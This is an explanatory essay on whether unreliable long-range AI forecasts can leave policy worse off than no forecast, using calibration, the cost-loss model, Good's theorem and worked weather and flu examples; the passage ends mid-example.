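# Can inaccurate long-range forecasts make AI policy worse than no forecast?

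## What the question asks and what counts as having no forecast

A long-range forecast is a statement about what will happen, or how likely it is, several years or more ahead. Research groups, expert panels and government offices now publish many such forecasts about artificial intelligence. Many are AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability; the rest concern jobs, economic growth or the chance of a catastrophe. Advocates urge governments to act on them by funding research, restricting developers, retraining workers or building power stations. Long-range forecasts often turn out wrong, so policymakers need to know whether an inaccurate forecast still helps, and whether acting on it could make policy worse than having no forecast.

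Kenneth Arrow, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, met a version of this problem while serving in the Weather Division of the US Army Air Forces during the Second World War. Some of his colleagues there forecast the weather for the following month. According to the biographical sketch *Kenneth J. Arrow* (1986), the division's young statisticians tested the methods then in use against historical averages for the date in question, so a forecaster had to be more accurate than the averages to show any ability. The monthly forecasts did no better than chance. According to a footnote in *Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2021), an economic model of when long-range forecasts matter, the result convinced the forecasters, who asked their superiors to let them stop. They were told that the Commanding General knew the forecasts were worthless but needed them "for planning purposes".

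The general's answer makes some sense, because officers planning flights, supplies and landings need to work from the same assumptions about next month's weather, and even a bad forecast provides them. But historical averages would have provided them just as well, without the risk that someone would reschedule an operation around a dry week that no forecaster could predict. Whether the forecasts did any harm depends on how the general's staff used them, which the anecdote doesn't cover.

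### Dates, probabilities, ranges and scenarios

Forecasters publish their views on AI in several forms, and readers easily mistake one for another.

The simplest kind of forecast is a date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The date would therefore not apply if a government imposed such a slowdown. The date is also new. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected the milestone soonest, gave only even odds that it would come before 2029.

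A forecast can give the probability of an event. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on a standing panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as a system on sale that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

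The same panel also gave a range. If AGI does come this century, the median expert puts a 25% chance on its arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Half of the probability therefore lies in a window 26 years wide, and a quarter lies after it. The "if" is easy to lose. An official who hears "AGI by 2050" may take that as an even bet, but the panel's chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. (Even that is rough, since the two figures are medians over a panel and need not come from the same people.)

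The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives the British government five scenarios, or stories about how AI might develop. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them and systems that do not act as their makers intended pose severe risks. The report assigns no likelihoods, assumes no policy intervention by the UK government, and states that the scenarios are not predictions. Officials are meant to test a policy against each one to find where it fails. But the report still forecasts that AI capabilities will keep rising, whichever scenario proves closest, and a planner who tests a policy only against these five has accepted that forecast.

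Readers can also mistake a scenario for a prediction of a specific date. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can be well after the most likely year, which can itself be unlikely. Someone who gives 2027 a 15% chance, and every other year less, thinks there is an 85% chance that 2027 is wrong.

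### Calibration, skill and base rate

Three terms are central to judging a forecast. The base rate is how often a given kind of event happens. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Skill is how much better a forecaster does than someone who simply states the base rate.

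Suppose an office looks back at 100 claims that some new technology would be on the market within ten years and finds that 20 came true, a base rate of 20%. Three forecasters had each given a probability for every claim in advance. The office grades them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. It then measures each forecaster's skill as the percentage by which they improve on the score from assigning the base rate of 20% to every claim.

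| Forecaster | Probabilities stated | Calibrated? | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% for every claim | Yes | 0.16 | 0% |
| B | 60% for 20 claims, of which 12 came true; 10% for the other 80, of which 8 came true | Yes | 0.12 | 25% |
| C | 100% for the same 20 claims, 0% for the same 80 | No | 0.16 | 0% |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. An investor with money for 20 projects who listens to A has to choose at random and can expect four successes, or twelve with B's help. A forecast about AI can easily have the same flaw. Someone might reason that technologies of this importance appear about once a century and put the chance for the next ten years at 10%. That forecast could be right on average over many centuries, but it wouldn't help a minister judge whether such a technology will arrive this decade.

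C sorted the claims exactly as well as B, but lost all its skill by overstating its confidence. An investor who wants only a ranking would do as well with C as with B. But an official who takes C at face value and cancels all preparation for the 80 technologies that C ruled out will be unprepared for the eight that arrive. A forecast's value therefore depends on how people use it as well as on its score. Antony Millner makes the same point in UC Santa Barbara's *Professor Antony Millner's Research on Long-Run Predictions Featured by American Economic Association* (2021), that measures of forecast skill need to be filtered through people's decision processes.

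### The no-forecast policy

Arrow's statisticians could use the average weather for the date as their "no forecast" baseline, but governments seldom have such a clear one. The no-forecast policy is what the decision maker would have done without the forecast, including any unspoken expectation behind it. The decision makers in the following examples would not say they had made a forecast, but each relies on an expectation about the future. An official who leaves the rules on AI alone acts as if AI will change slowly enough for the current rules to remain suitable. A finance ministry that copies last year's research budget and adds inflation is extrapolating. A benefits agency that signs a ten-year contract for call-centre staff is assuming that people will still answer most of its calls in year nine.

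A policy can also depend on an unstated expectation that AI will keep improving. Chatham House, the London policy institute, gives the example of a government action that succeeds only if AI performance keeps growing linearly, and advises policymakers to work out what they would lose if performance levelled off.

An official duty to forecast does not remove the unspoken expectation either. Richard Danzig, then chairman of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recounts in *Driving in the Dark* (2011) that US law required the Department of Defense to produce a 20-year forecast of the security environment every four years. He also quotes the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich, who says that bureaucrats would prefer not to think about the future and that, where they tolerate such exercises, they try to make sure the result looks very much like the world they have already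 planned for. In that case the written forecast repeats the expectation they would have acted on without it.

"More of the same" is also ambiguous. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the longest software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. The length of these tasks rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. One official might take "no change" to mean that the figure stays at 12 hours. Another might take it to mean that the trend continues, in which case a further 180-fold rise over the next 23 months would bring the figure to 2,160 hours, more than a working year, by January 2028. Both would say they were assuming nothing unusual. Anyone judging whether a forecast improved on the no-forecast policy must first establish which assumption that policy was based on.

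A crude baseline can still be hard to beat. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions from experts in a long study of political and economic judgement. He and Dan Gardner reported in Cato Unbound in 2011 that the average expert did slightly worse than simple rules that always predicted more of the same.

A fair test compares a forecast with the no-forecast policy. Every long-range forecast fails when compared with perfect knowledge, so a critic who uses that standard would have to reject good forecasts along with bad ones. Advocates of a poor forecast do roughly the opposite and compare it with an imaginary state of knowing nothing, which makes any forecast look like an improvement. Compared with the calendar averages, the general's forecasts were worth nothing at best, and they did harm whenever his staff departed from the averages because of them.

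### False confidence, anchoring and premature commitment

How could a forecast leave someone worse off than the calendar? There are three harms to look for.

False confidence is the belief that a forecast is more reliable than it is. Sometimes the forecaster creates it, as C did, but often the reader does. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that probabilities usually come from a grounded method, as an insurer's do, so people tend to trust a risk stated as a number more than one stated in words, even when the number is a guess. People also drop qualifications when they repeat a forecast. Lifland and colleagues wrote "likely" and "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", but an official who is short of space may write only "2027".

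Anchoring means staying too close to a number one has heard, even after learning that it is weak evidence. Someone who has planned around 2027, and then learns that the forecasters' median was later, may shift to 2028 when it would be more sensible to start again from the whole range of forecast dates. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about anchoring among forecasters too. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters had an incentive to predict one another's estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor conjecture that, now the median answers are public, people in a future round could start from those medians and adjust them slightly. The estimates would then draw closer together though no one had learned anything new, and a minister might well read the agreement as evidence.

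Premature commitment means making a choice that is hard to reverse when better information is on its way. Danzig's main example is armoured vehicles. Under Robert McNamara, the Pentagon planned most of its investment around a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, on the theory that forces equipped for that could handle anything easier. In Iraq and Afghanistan, it then had to use vehicles designed to fight the Soviet Union. The Abrams tank burned a lot of fuel in places where fuel was hard to deliver, and the armoured personnel carriers were particularly vulnerable to bombs planted in roads. Danzig finds the same problem in space systems, which take years to build, are designed around today's threat forecasts, and can hardly be altered after launch.

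This harm can occur without a published forecast. The benefits agency with the ten-year contract committed itself prematurely because of an expectation that nobody wrote down. Its mistake should count as a harm of having no forecast when that option is compared with the damage that forecasts do.

### The dispute over acting on AI forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that forecasts of AI catastrophe are far too unreliable for policy, and that governments should prefer measures that do good on balance even if the risk is negligible. The usual reply is that nobody can avoid forecasting. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) repeats the futurists' phrase "Every policy is a prediction", and the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch argues in *One without the Other* that a policy prescription contains claims about future consequences and so counts as a prediction. Spokojny (2022),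 in *Forecasting in Policymaking*, concludes that officials who spell out their assumptions can test them, and Scoblic (2020) and a co-author, in *A Better Crystal Ball*, want explicit estimates in place of simplistic extrapolation from the past. The reply is right that policies rest on forecasts, and Narayanan and Kapoor are themselves open to forecasts of nearer AI milestones. But it does not follow that a particular published forecast is better than the expectation it would replace, or that officials will handle it well. Spokojny concedes that the research to show whether forecasting techniques can be built into policymaking does not yet exist. Showing that a published forecast is poor does not establish that the unspoken one is any better either. The two sides disagree about which is better, and that has to be judged separately for each decision.

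### Five questions, in order

Anyone making that comparison can work through five questions in order, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. What is the decision? It needs an action, a price and a date by which someone must choose. "Should we prepare for AGI?" is too vague for any forecast to help with. "Should the agency sign for ten years of call-centre staff in March, or for two?" will do.
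2. What would the decision maker do otherwise, and what expectation lies behind that? If the agency would sign the two-year contract under every forecast it could plausibly hear, it can stop here, since no forecast will change anything.
3. How good is the forecast, compared with that expectation? Calibration and skill come in at this point, along with any condition the forecasters attached.
4. Who will use it, and how? A careful analyst and a hurried committee can take the same 40% and do very different things with it.
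5. How reversible is the action? If the agency can leave the contract after two years at a modest fee, it can afford to act on a forecast that would be much too weak to justify closing every call centre and selling the buildings.

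## Calculating what a forecast is worth to a decision

Meteorologists use the cost-loss model to calculate what a forecast is worth to the person who acts on it. David Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model to a 1922 article on weather warnings by Anders Ångström. The model has one event that may or may not happen and one precaution that prevents all of the damage. The precaution costs C whether or not the event happens. If the event happens without the precaution, the loss is L.

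| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

If the chance of the event is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, while the precaution always costs C. The precaution is therefore cheaper on average when p is above a threshold, the cost-loss ratio C/L. Someone whose precaution costs a fifth of the loss should take it whenever the chance of the event is above 20%.

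A decision maker who knows only the base rate, b, has two fixed policies to choose from. Always taking the precaution costs C, and never taking it costs bL on average. With a perfect forecast, the decision maker would pay for the precaution only when the event was coming, at an average cost of bC. Richardson scores a real forecast by how much of that possible saving it delivers, and calls the result its relative value, V:

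V = (cost without the forecast − cost with the forecast) ÷ (cost without the forecast − cost with a perfect forecast)

The numerator is the forecast value. V is 0 for the no-forecast policy and 1 for a perfect forecast, and it is negative if acting on the forecast gives worse results than ignoring it.

Richardson's formula uses the cheaper of the two fixed policies as the no-forecast policy, but real governments may not choose it. If officials do nothing out of habit when the base rate already justifies preparing, almost any alarming forecast will look valuable, even though checking the base rate would have helped just as much.

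*How to judge the quality and value of weather forecast products* (Thornes and Stephenson, 2001) calculates V for frost forecasts that Britain's Met Office issued for a stretch of the M62 motorway in the winter of 1995/96. It covers the 77 nights when the road surface fell to 5°C or below. The road froze on 33 of these nights. The forecasters predicted 29 of those frosts, along with six that didn't occur. The paper assumes that salting cost £20,000 a night and that an unsalted frost cost £160,000 in accidents and delays, a cost-loss ratio of 0.125. Salting on all 77 nights would have cost £1.54 million, salting according to the forecast cost £1.34 million, and a perfect forecast would have reduced the cost to £0.66 million. The forecasts therefore saved £0.20 million of a possible £0.88 million, so V was 0.23. The forecasters were right on 87% of the nights, but the four frosts they missed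 cost £0.64 million, almost as much as the £0.70 million spent on salting.

Judging by the percentage of correct forecasts can even rank a less useful forecaster above a more useful one. Thornes and Stephenson compared two companies' snow forecasts for the same site and winter. Company A was right on 81% of days and company B on 79%. But A missed seven of the 16 days with snow and gave seven false alarms, while B missed one snow day and gave 15 false alarms. At a cost-loss ratio of 0.125, A's forecasts had a V of 0.08 and B's had a V of 0.64.

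### A worked example with invented numbers

In an example with invented numbers, a government must decide whether to prepare for a dangerous AI capability that may arrive within five years. The base rate for its arrival is 0.3. Preparing costs 20 whether or not the capability arrives, and being caught unprepared costs 100. Never preparing would cost 30 on average, so without a forecast the government prepares. With a perfect forecast, it would prepare only when the capability was coming, which would cut the average cost to 6. The most that any forecast could save is therefore 14.

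The government now asks some forecasters for a yes or a no, and prepares only if they answer "yes". Suppose first that the forecasters are good, with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. There is a 0.27 chance (0.3 × 0.9) that the capability is coming and they answer "yes", and a 0.14 chance (0.7 × 0.2) that it is not coming and they still answer "yes". The government therefore prepares with probability 0.41, at an average cost of 8.2. There is also a 0.03 chance that the capability arrives after a "no", which adds 3 to the average cost. The total is 11.2, a saving of 8.8, and V is 0.63.

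Weak forecasters, with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4, answer "yes" with probability 0.18 + 0.28 = 0.46, so preparing costs 9.2 on average. The capability arrives after a "no" with probability 0.12, which adds an expected loss of 12. The total is 21.2, so following their forecasts leaves the government 1.2 worse off than preparing without asking anyone.

The forecasts do contain some information. Of the 0.46 chance of a "yes", 0.18 comes from cases where the capability arrives, so its probability after a "yes" is 0.18/0.46, or 0.39. After a "no" it is 0.12/0.54, or 0.22. Both figures are above the threshold of 0.20, so an official who knew the forecasters' record would prepare after either answer, at a cost of 20. The forecast is worth exactly zero to her because it doesn't change her decision. It does harm only when someone believes a "no" and therefore doesn't prepare.

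### The close-call rule

The same reasoning gives a general rule for yes/no forecasts that people take at face value. If the government would prepare without a forecast, the forecast changes what it does only after a "no". Dropping the precaution then saves C but adds an average loss of L times the probability of the event after a "no", so it helps only if that probability is below C/L. If the government would do nothing without a forecast, the forecast changes what it does only after a "yes", and taking the precaution then helps only if the probability of the event after a "yes" is above C/L. Such a forecast therefore helps only if C/L lies between the event's probability after a "no" and its probability after a "yes".

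That range is 0.22 to 0.39 for the weak forecasters and 0.05 to 0.66 for the good ones. The table keeps L at 100 and varies the cost of preparing.

| Cost of preparing | Best policy without a forecast | Saving from the weak forecast at face value | Saving for someone who knows its record | Saving from the good forecast at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Prepare, cost 20 | −1.2 | 0 | 8.8 |
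| 30 | Either, cost 30 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 14.7 |
| 40 | Do nothing, cost 30 | −0.4 | 0 | 10.6 |

When preparing costs 30, the base rate equals the threshold, so the government has no reason to prefer either choice and even a weak forecast is useful. At 20 and 40 it already has a fairly good reason to choose one way, and following the weak forecast sometimes leads it to the worse choice. Weak forecasts therefore help when the choice is close but do harm when it is clearer. The harm can be much larger. If preparing cost 5, following the weak forecast would raise the average cost from 5 to 14.3. Even the good forecast would do slight harm, raising it to 5.05, since a 5% chance of losing 100 is enough to justify a precaution that costs 5.

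Briggs and Ruppert (2004), in *Assessing the skill of yes/no predictions*, derived the upper limit of the range for cases in which the default is not to act, such as a healthy woman deciding whether to have a mammogram. They also built a statistical test for whether a set of past predictions clears it. They point out that the same predictions can be valuable to one person and useless to another whose losses from a mistake differ.

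The Met Office frost forecasts fit the rule. Frost followed four of the 42 forecasts of "no frost", a probability of 0.095, and 29 of the 35 forecasts of frost, a probability of 0.83. The assumed ratio of 0.125 is only just inside the range between these probabilities, which is why V was so low. A council with a ratio of 0.05 should have salted every night. Thornes and Stephenson also listed V for higher cost-loss ratios, but they mistakenly compared the forecasts with salting every night even where never salting would have been cheaper. At a ratio of 0.8 they give V as 0.84, but it is only 0.15 when the forecasts are compared with never salting.

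In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson shows that V is highest when C/L equals the base rate, and that its maximum is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the weak forecasters this is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which matches the 4.2 saved out of a possible 21 when preparing costs 30. He found the same pattern in real forecasts of rain five days ahead. Users with C/L near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, and those with C/L below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none.

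### Probabilities instead of yes or no

A yes/no forecast has a built-in probability threshold, which may not suit the person using it. Richardson's *Obtaining economic value from the EPS* gives an example from a system that forecasts the probability of unusually warm weather. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 who acts whenever the forecast probability is at least 10% gets 40% of the value of perfect forecasts. If the same user acts only when the probability is above 50%, the forecasts have no value. An AI forecaster who reports only that some capability is "likely" or "unlikely" chooses the threshold for every reader.

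The weak forecasters would have done no harm if they had answered "39%" and "22%" instead of "yes" and "no". A government with a ratio of 0.2 would have prepared after both answers, one with a ratio of 0.4 would have prepared after neither, and one with a ratio of 0.3 would have saved its 4.2. This holds for calibrated probabilities in general. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the best anyone can do with the stated probabilities alone is to act as though they were correct, whatever the decision. It also proves that only perfectly calibrated forecasts have this property for every decision. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) states that people who act on calibrated forecasts never do worse, over the whole series, than if the forecaster had stated the base rate each time.

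So a calibrated probability can be useless, but it is safe to take at face value. The harm in the example came from reading "no" as 0% when it meant 22%, the same overconfidence that eliminated forecaster C's skill in the earlier table. Users can sometimes correct for a forecaster's poor calibration. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) describes doing this by relabelling the forecasts. If events given a 40% chance happen 20% of the time, and those given 60% happen 80% of the time, users can read 40% as 20% and 60% as 80%.

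Relabelling requires a past record. CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value*, a guide from an Australian weather research centre, warns that a threshold chosen from past performance may do worse than expected if the sample was small or conditions have since changed. Both problems are likely when forecasting AI.

### Good's theorem

The official who knew the weak forecasters' record could not expect to do worse by listening to them. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved more generally that free information, properly used, cannot lower the expected utility of a decision. (Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. In the example, it is the cost with a minus sign.) Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide than one based on less.

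Whatever you would have done without the information, you can still do after receiving it, and you will switch only when the information makes another option look better. Choosing after you receive the information must therefore be at least as good, on average, as choosing before.

In symbols, let K be the possible states of the world, e the possible answers, A the available actions and U(A, K) the utility of action A in state K. Define

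g(A, e) = the sum over K of P(K) × P(e | K) × U(A, K)

which is the part of an action's expected utility that comes from the cases where the answer is e.

- Deciding now gives the maximum over A of [the sum over e of g(A, e)].
- Deciding after the answer gives the sum over e of P(e) × the maximum over A of [the sum over K of P(K | e) × U(A, K)]. By Bayes' rule, P(e) × P(K | e) equals P(K) × P(e | K), so this is the sum over e of [the maximum over A of g(A, e)].

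The two calculations differ only in whether the maximum comes before or after the sum. The sum of the maximums is never smaller than the maximum of the sums, and it is larger unless one action is best, or tied for best, after every answer.

The weak forecast with preparation at 30 shows the mechanism. The entries are costs (g with the sign reversed), so smaller is better.

| | "Yes" | "No" | Total |
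|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 13.8 | 16.2 | 30 |
| Do nothing | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Cheaper action for each answer | 13.8 | 12 | 25.8 |

When preparation costs 20, the entries for preparing are 9.2 and 10.8. Preparing is then cheaper after either answer, so the information is worth nothing. The government that takes a "no" at face value pays 12 instead of 10.8, which is the 1.2 it lost.

Others made this argument before Good. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a very similar one in 1931, about someone who bets repeatedly with or without extra facts about each bet. Torsell illustrates it with coins of different colours and biases. A gambler who can see each coin's colour can still bet as if she could not, and she changes her bet only when another has a higher expected payoff. Frank Ramsey had proved a version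 in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages published after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). L. J. Savage proved another in 1954, in the book that set out the decision theory Good used.

The theorem is about expected value, so true information can still lead to a worse result. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so she would stay in. She then learns that it is not raining, which raises the average for going out to 10. She goes out, finds that it is windy, and ends up 2 worse off than if she had stayed in. Learning whether it was raining still had positive expected value, because going out unless it rains is worth 9.3 on average, compared with 8 for always staying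 in. A government that acted on a sound forecast and regretted it may be in the same position, so one bad outcome is little evidence that the forecast was harmful.

The proof depends on several assumptions, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out most of them, with a counterexample for each.

1. The information is free, or nearly so, in time as well as money.
2. The information is true, and it is exactly one of a set of possible answers that together cover every case.
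3. The decision maker will revise her probabilities by Bayes' rule, and knows that she will. Skyrms's counterexample is a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes.
4. She will then choose the action that is best by her revised probabilities. A compulsive loser would revise correctly and pick the worst.
5. Getting the information does not change the event or the options. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he lights it to make sure that it is.
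6. She maximises expected utility as Savage defined it. Under Richard Jeffrey's rival theory, in which a person's own choice can count as evidence about the world, the theorem fails.

Some philosophers doubt the theorem even as advice to a careful person. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that it may be false, and that the sound advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. On their view, gathering information is rational only when it is a way of doing that. Under both kinds of advice, the official who prepares after either answer has nothing to gain by asking.

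Forecasts can violate these assumptions in ways that can make their value negative, and the weak forecast shows one of these ways. When the forecasters answer "no", the government learns only that they gave that answer, not that the capability won't arrive. A government that treats the answer as certain to be right has not updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

The proof of Good's theorem also relies on the decision maker's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose an official believes that the weak forecasters have a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. She meets the theorem's conditions and expects to save 8.8 by following the forecasters, but she will lose 1.2 on average. The theorem rules out an average loss only for people who know how much to trust a source, and an AI policy maker often doesn't.

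### What an AI policy maker can estimate

The model has five inputs: the base rate, the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, C and L. C, the cost of a precaution, is usually the easiest to estimate. A government can budget for a testing laboratory or a stock of protective equipment. The cost of restricting developers is harder to estimate because it includes the lost benefits of products they would otherwise have built.

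The loss is harder to estimate, partly because real precautions rarely prevent all of it. Richardson shows that the model still works if L is the part of the loss that the precaution would prevent. Using this smaller L can reverse a decision. Suppose preparing still costs 20 but reduces the damage from 100 to 40, preventing 60. The threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.33, which is above the base rate, so the best policy without a forecast is now to do nothing. The threshold is also now within the weak forecasters' range, and following them saves 1.6 instead of losing 1.2. An official who considers only how bad the event would be, and not how much the precaution would help, can therefore misjudge both the best policy and the forecast's worth.

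If a loss is too large or strange to price, a government may be able to do the analysis without pricing it. Richardson points out that the threshold is the probability at which the user is indifferent between paying for the precaution and taking the risk. Officials could therefore ask ministers how likely a disaster would have to be before they would pay for the precaution. Ministers who especially dread the disaster will name a lower figure than C/L, and the rest of the analysis can use that figure instead. Their answer is still only a judgement, and may change with the wording of the question.

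The forecasters' hit rate and false-alarm rate are the weakest part of the calculation. Thornes and Stephenson had 77 nights to count, whereas a particular AI capability arrives only once. Even a handful of comparable cases would not help much. By their figures, a hit rate of 0.6 estimated from five events has a standard error of about 0.17, so it would be hard to tell the weak forecasters from people with a hit rate of 0.4, who would do no better than guessing. A government has to use rates from the record of other forecasts, which will fit only roughly.

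A policymaker who has no idea which rates are right can average them, because the expected cost of following a yes/no forecast changes linearly with each rate. Suppose that preparing costs 20 and the forecasters are equally likely to have a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, which would save 2.6 compared with always preparing, or 0.5 for both, which would lose 5. Following them loses 1.2 on average, the same as if the rates were known to be 0.6 and 0.4. The chance that they have the better rates therefore doesn't make the forecast worth following.

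### Using a range for the cost-loss ratio

A government that cannot settle on one cost-loss ratio (C/L) can use a range. Wilks (2001), in *A skill score based on economic value for probability forecasts*, proposed plotting a forecast's value against every possible ratio, so that users can read off the values for their own range. For a yes/no forecast, a quicker method is to compare the plausible range of C/L with the range between the event's probability after a "no" and its probability after a "yes".

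If preparing costs between 10 and 20 and the loss is between 100 and 400, the ratio is between 0.025 and 0.2. That is below the weak forecasters' range, which starts at 0.22, so the government should prepare even if they say "no", and it doesn't need more precise estimates. If instead the loss is 100 and preparing costs between 25 and 35, the ratio is between 0.25 and 0.35. That is inside the forecasters' range, so following them is better than either fixed policy.

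The decision is harder when following the forecast would help at some plausible costs and hurt at others. With a loss of 100 and a cost anywhere from 15 to 30, following the weak forecast could lose 3.9 or save 4.2. The result changes at a cost of 22, so the useful next step is to find out whether the true cost is above or below 22. This may help more than a better estimate of the loss or another round of forecasting.

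Someone who has to choose before the range narrows should divide the average cost by the average loss rather than average the ratios. Suppose preparing costs 20, and the loss is equally likely to be 50 or 350. The ratios are 0.4 and 0.06, which average 0.23. An official who used that as her threshold would do nothing about an event with a 20% chance. But the average loss is 200, so doing nothing costs 40 on average, twice as much as preparing, and the right threshold is 0.1. This assumes that the size of the loss is unrelated to whether the event happens. A small chance of an enormous loss lowers the right threshold much more than it lowers the average ratio.

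The real cost-loss ratios that Richardson collected were all low: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards and 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft. If cheap AI precautions against very large losses have similar ratios, the government should take them even without a forecast. The main risk is then an unreliable forecast that no loss is coming, which could persuade the government to stop taking precautions, whereas an unreliable forecast of a loss would leave its policy unchanged.

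## How a forecast comes to be worth less than nothing

Under Good's theorem, a forecast cannot have negative expected value for people who know how far to trust it, revise their probabilities correctly, and face the same event and options afterwards. In AI policy, these conditions can fail because users trust a wrong probability, the forecaster's model has slightly wrong equations, advisers cannot agree on one probability, or other people react to the forecast.

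### Trusting the wrong probability

In the running example, where preparing costs 20 and being caught unprepared costs 100, the government prepares unless a forecast leads it not to. Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 5% chance, and the government therefore doesn't prepare. If events that this forecaster rates at 5% actually happen 25% of the time, not preparing costs 25 on average, so the forecast leaves the government 5 worse off than it would have been with no forecast.

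An equally large error can be harmless. A forecaster who says 45% when the real figure is 25% has also missed by 20 points, but the government prepares either way. An error does harm when the stated and real probabilities lie on opposite sides of the cost-loss ratio. The harm equals the loss multiplied by the gap between the real probability and that ratio, or 100 × (0.25 − 0.20) = 5. Needless preparation wastes at most 20, whereas a government that fails to prepare for a disaster that is certain to happen loses 100 instead of spending 20.

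Standard accuracy scores can rate two forecasts equally even when acting on one costs much more than acting on the other. Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* that, for two common scores and bell-shaped forecasts, a forecast that is too high gets the same expected score as one that is too low by the same amount.

They then tested real forecasts from the FluSight Challenge, in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects flu predictions from research teams. They imagined an official who must decide, in the week when flu-like illness first rises above its usual baseline, whether to pay for extra vaccination. A season counted as severe if flu-like illness peaked above 6.6% of outpatient visits. The official could act on a model's probability of a severe season or on the historical frequency of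 severe seasons, 32%. Gerlee and colleagues averaged each model's relative value, V, over cost-loss ratios from 0.05 to 0.95.

The seven models in the table had average values from 0.47 down to −2.60, and five were below zero. Accuracy was a poor guide to value. The model with the highest average value ranked second to last on the CDC's accuracy score, and the most accurate model averaged −0.10. The model with the second-highest average value, 0.06, was the least accurate and used only data from past seasons.

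Most of the negative averages came from low cost-loss ratios. An official with a low ratio who relies on the 32% prepares every year, while one who believes a model's very low probability doesn't prepare, saving a small sum in most years but suffering the full loss in a severe one. The real ratios Richardson collected were all in this low range. Most of the models had positive value at other ratios, so an average over the whole range may not describe any actual official.

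The sample also has only seven usable seasons, just one of them severe. Suppose preparing costs 5, the loss is 100, and a model always puts the chance of a severe season below 5%. An official who follows it never prepares and pays 100 over the seven years. Preparing every year would have cost 35, and preparing only for the severe season, with perfect foresight, would have cost 5, so V is (35 − 100)/(35 − 5), or about −2.2. If the one severe season had been mild, the same model would have scored a perfect 1. The study shows that a sophisticated forecast can do worse than a base rate, but seven seasons are too few to establish how often flu models do so.

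Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that people who are unsure whether they will revise their probabilities correctly can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. His argument applies to the weak forecasters when preparing costs 20. Their forecast can't help an office that knows their record and harms one that takes it at face value, so any chance of that makes it worse in expectation than no forecast. An official whose minister hears "unlikely" as "impossible" may do better not to commission such a forecast.

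### A model that is slightly wrong

A model that forecasts decades ahead usually has no track record that could be used to correct its probabilities. Its makers may argue instead that the model is close enough to the truth for its probabilities to be roughly right. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) presents a simulation in which that argument fails.

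They imagine a pond in which the number of fish changes every week. Let x be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. The forecaster's model is

next week's x = 4x(1 − x)

The true rule is 90% of this formula plus 10% of another, (16/5)(x − 2x³ + x⁴). The true rule and this formula never differ by more than 0.005 in a single week.

The pond is chaotic, so a tiny error in counting the fish soon ruins any exact prediction. A forecaster can allow for this by running many slightly different counts through the model and reporting how often each result comes up. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 starting counts through both the model and the true rule, and sorted the results into 32 bands. After two weeks and after four, the two sets overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they barely overlapped, so the model gave very low probabilities to the real outcomes and high ones to outcomes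 that did not occur. When Frigg and colleagues repeated the exercise from 2,048 starting points, the eight-week probabilities agreed with the true ones in about a quarter of cases and were seriously misleading in almost half.

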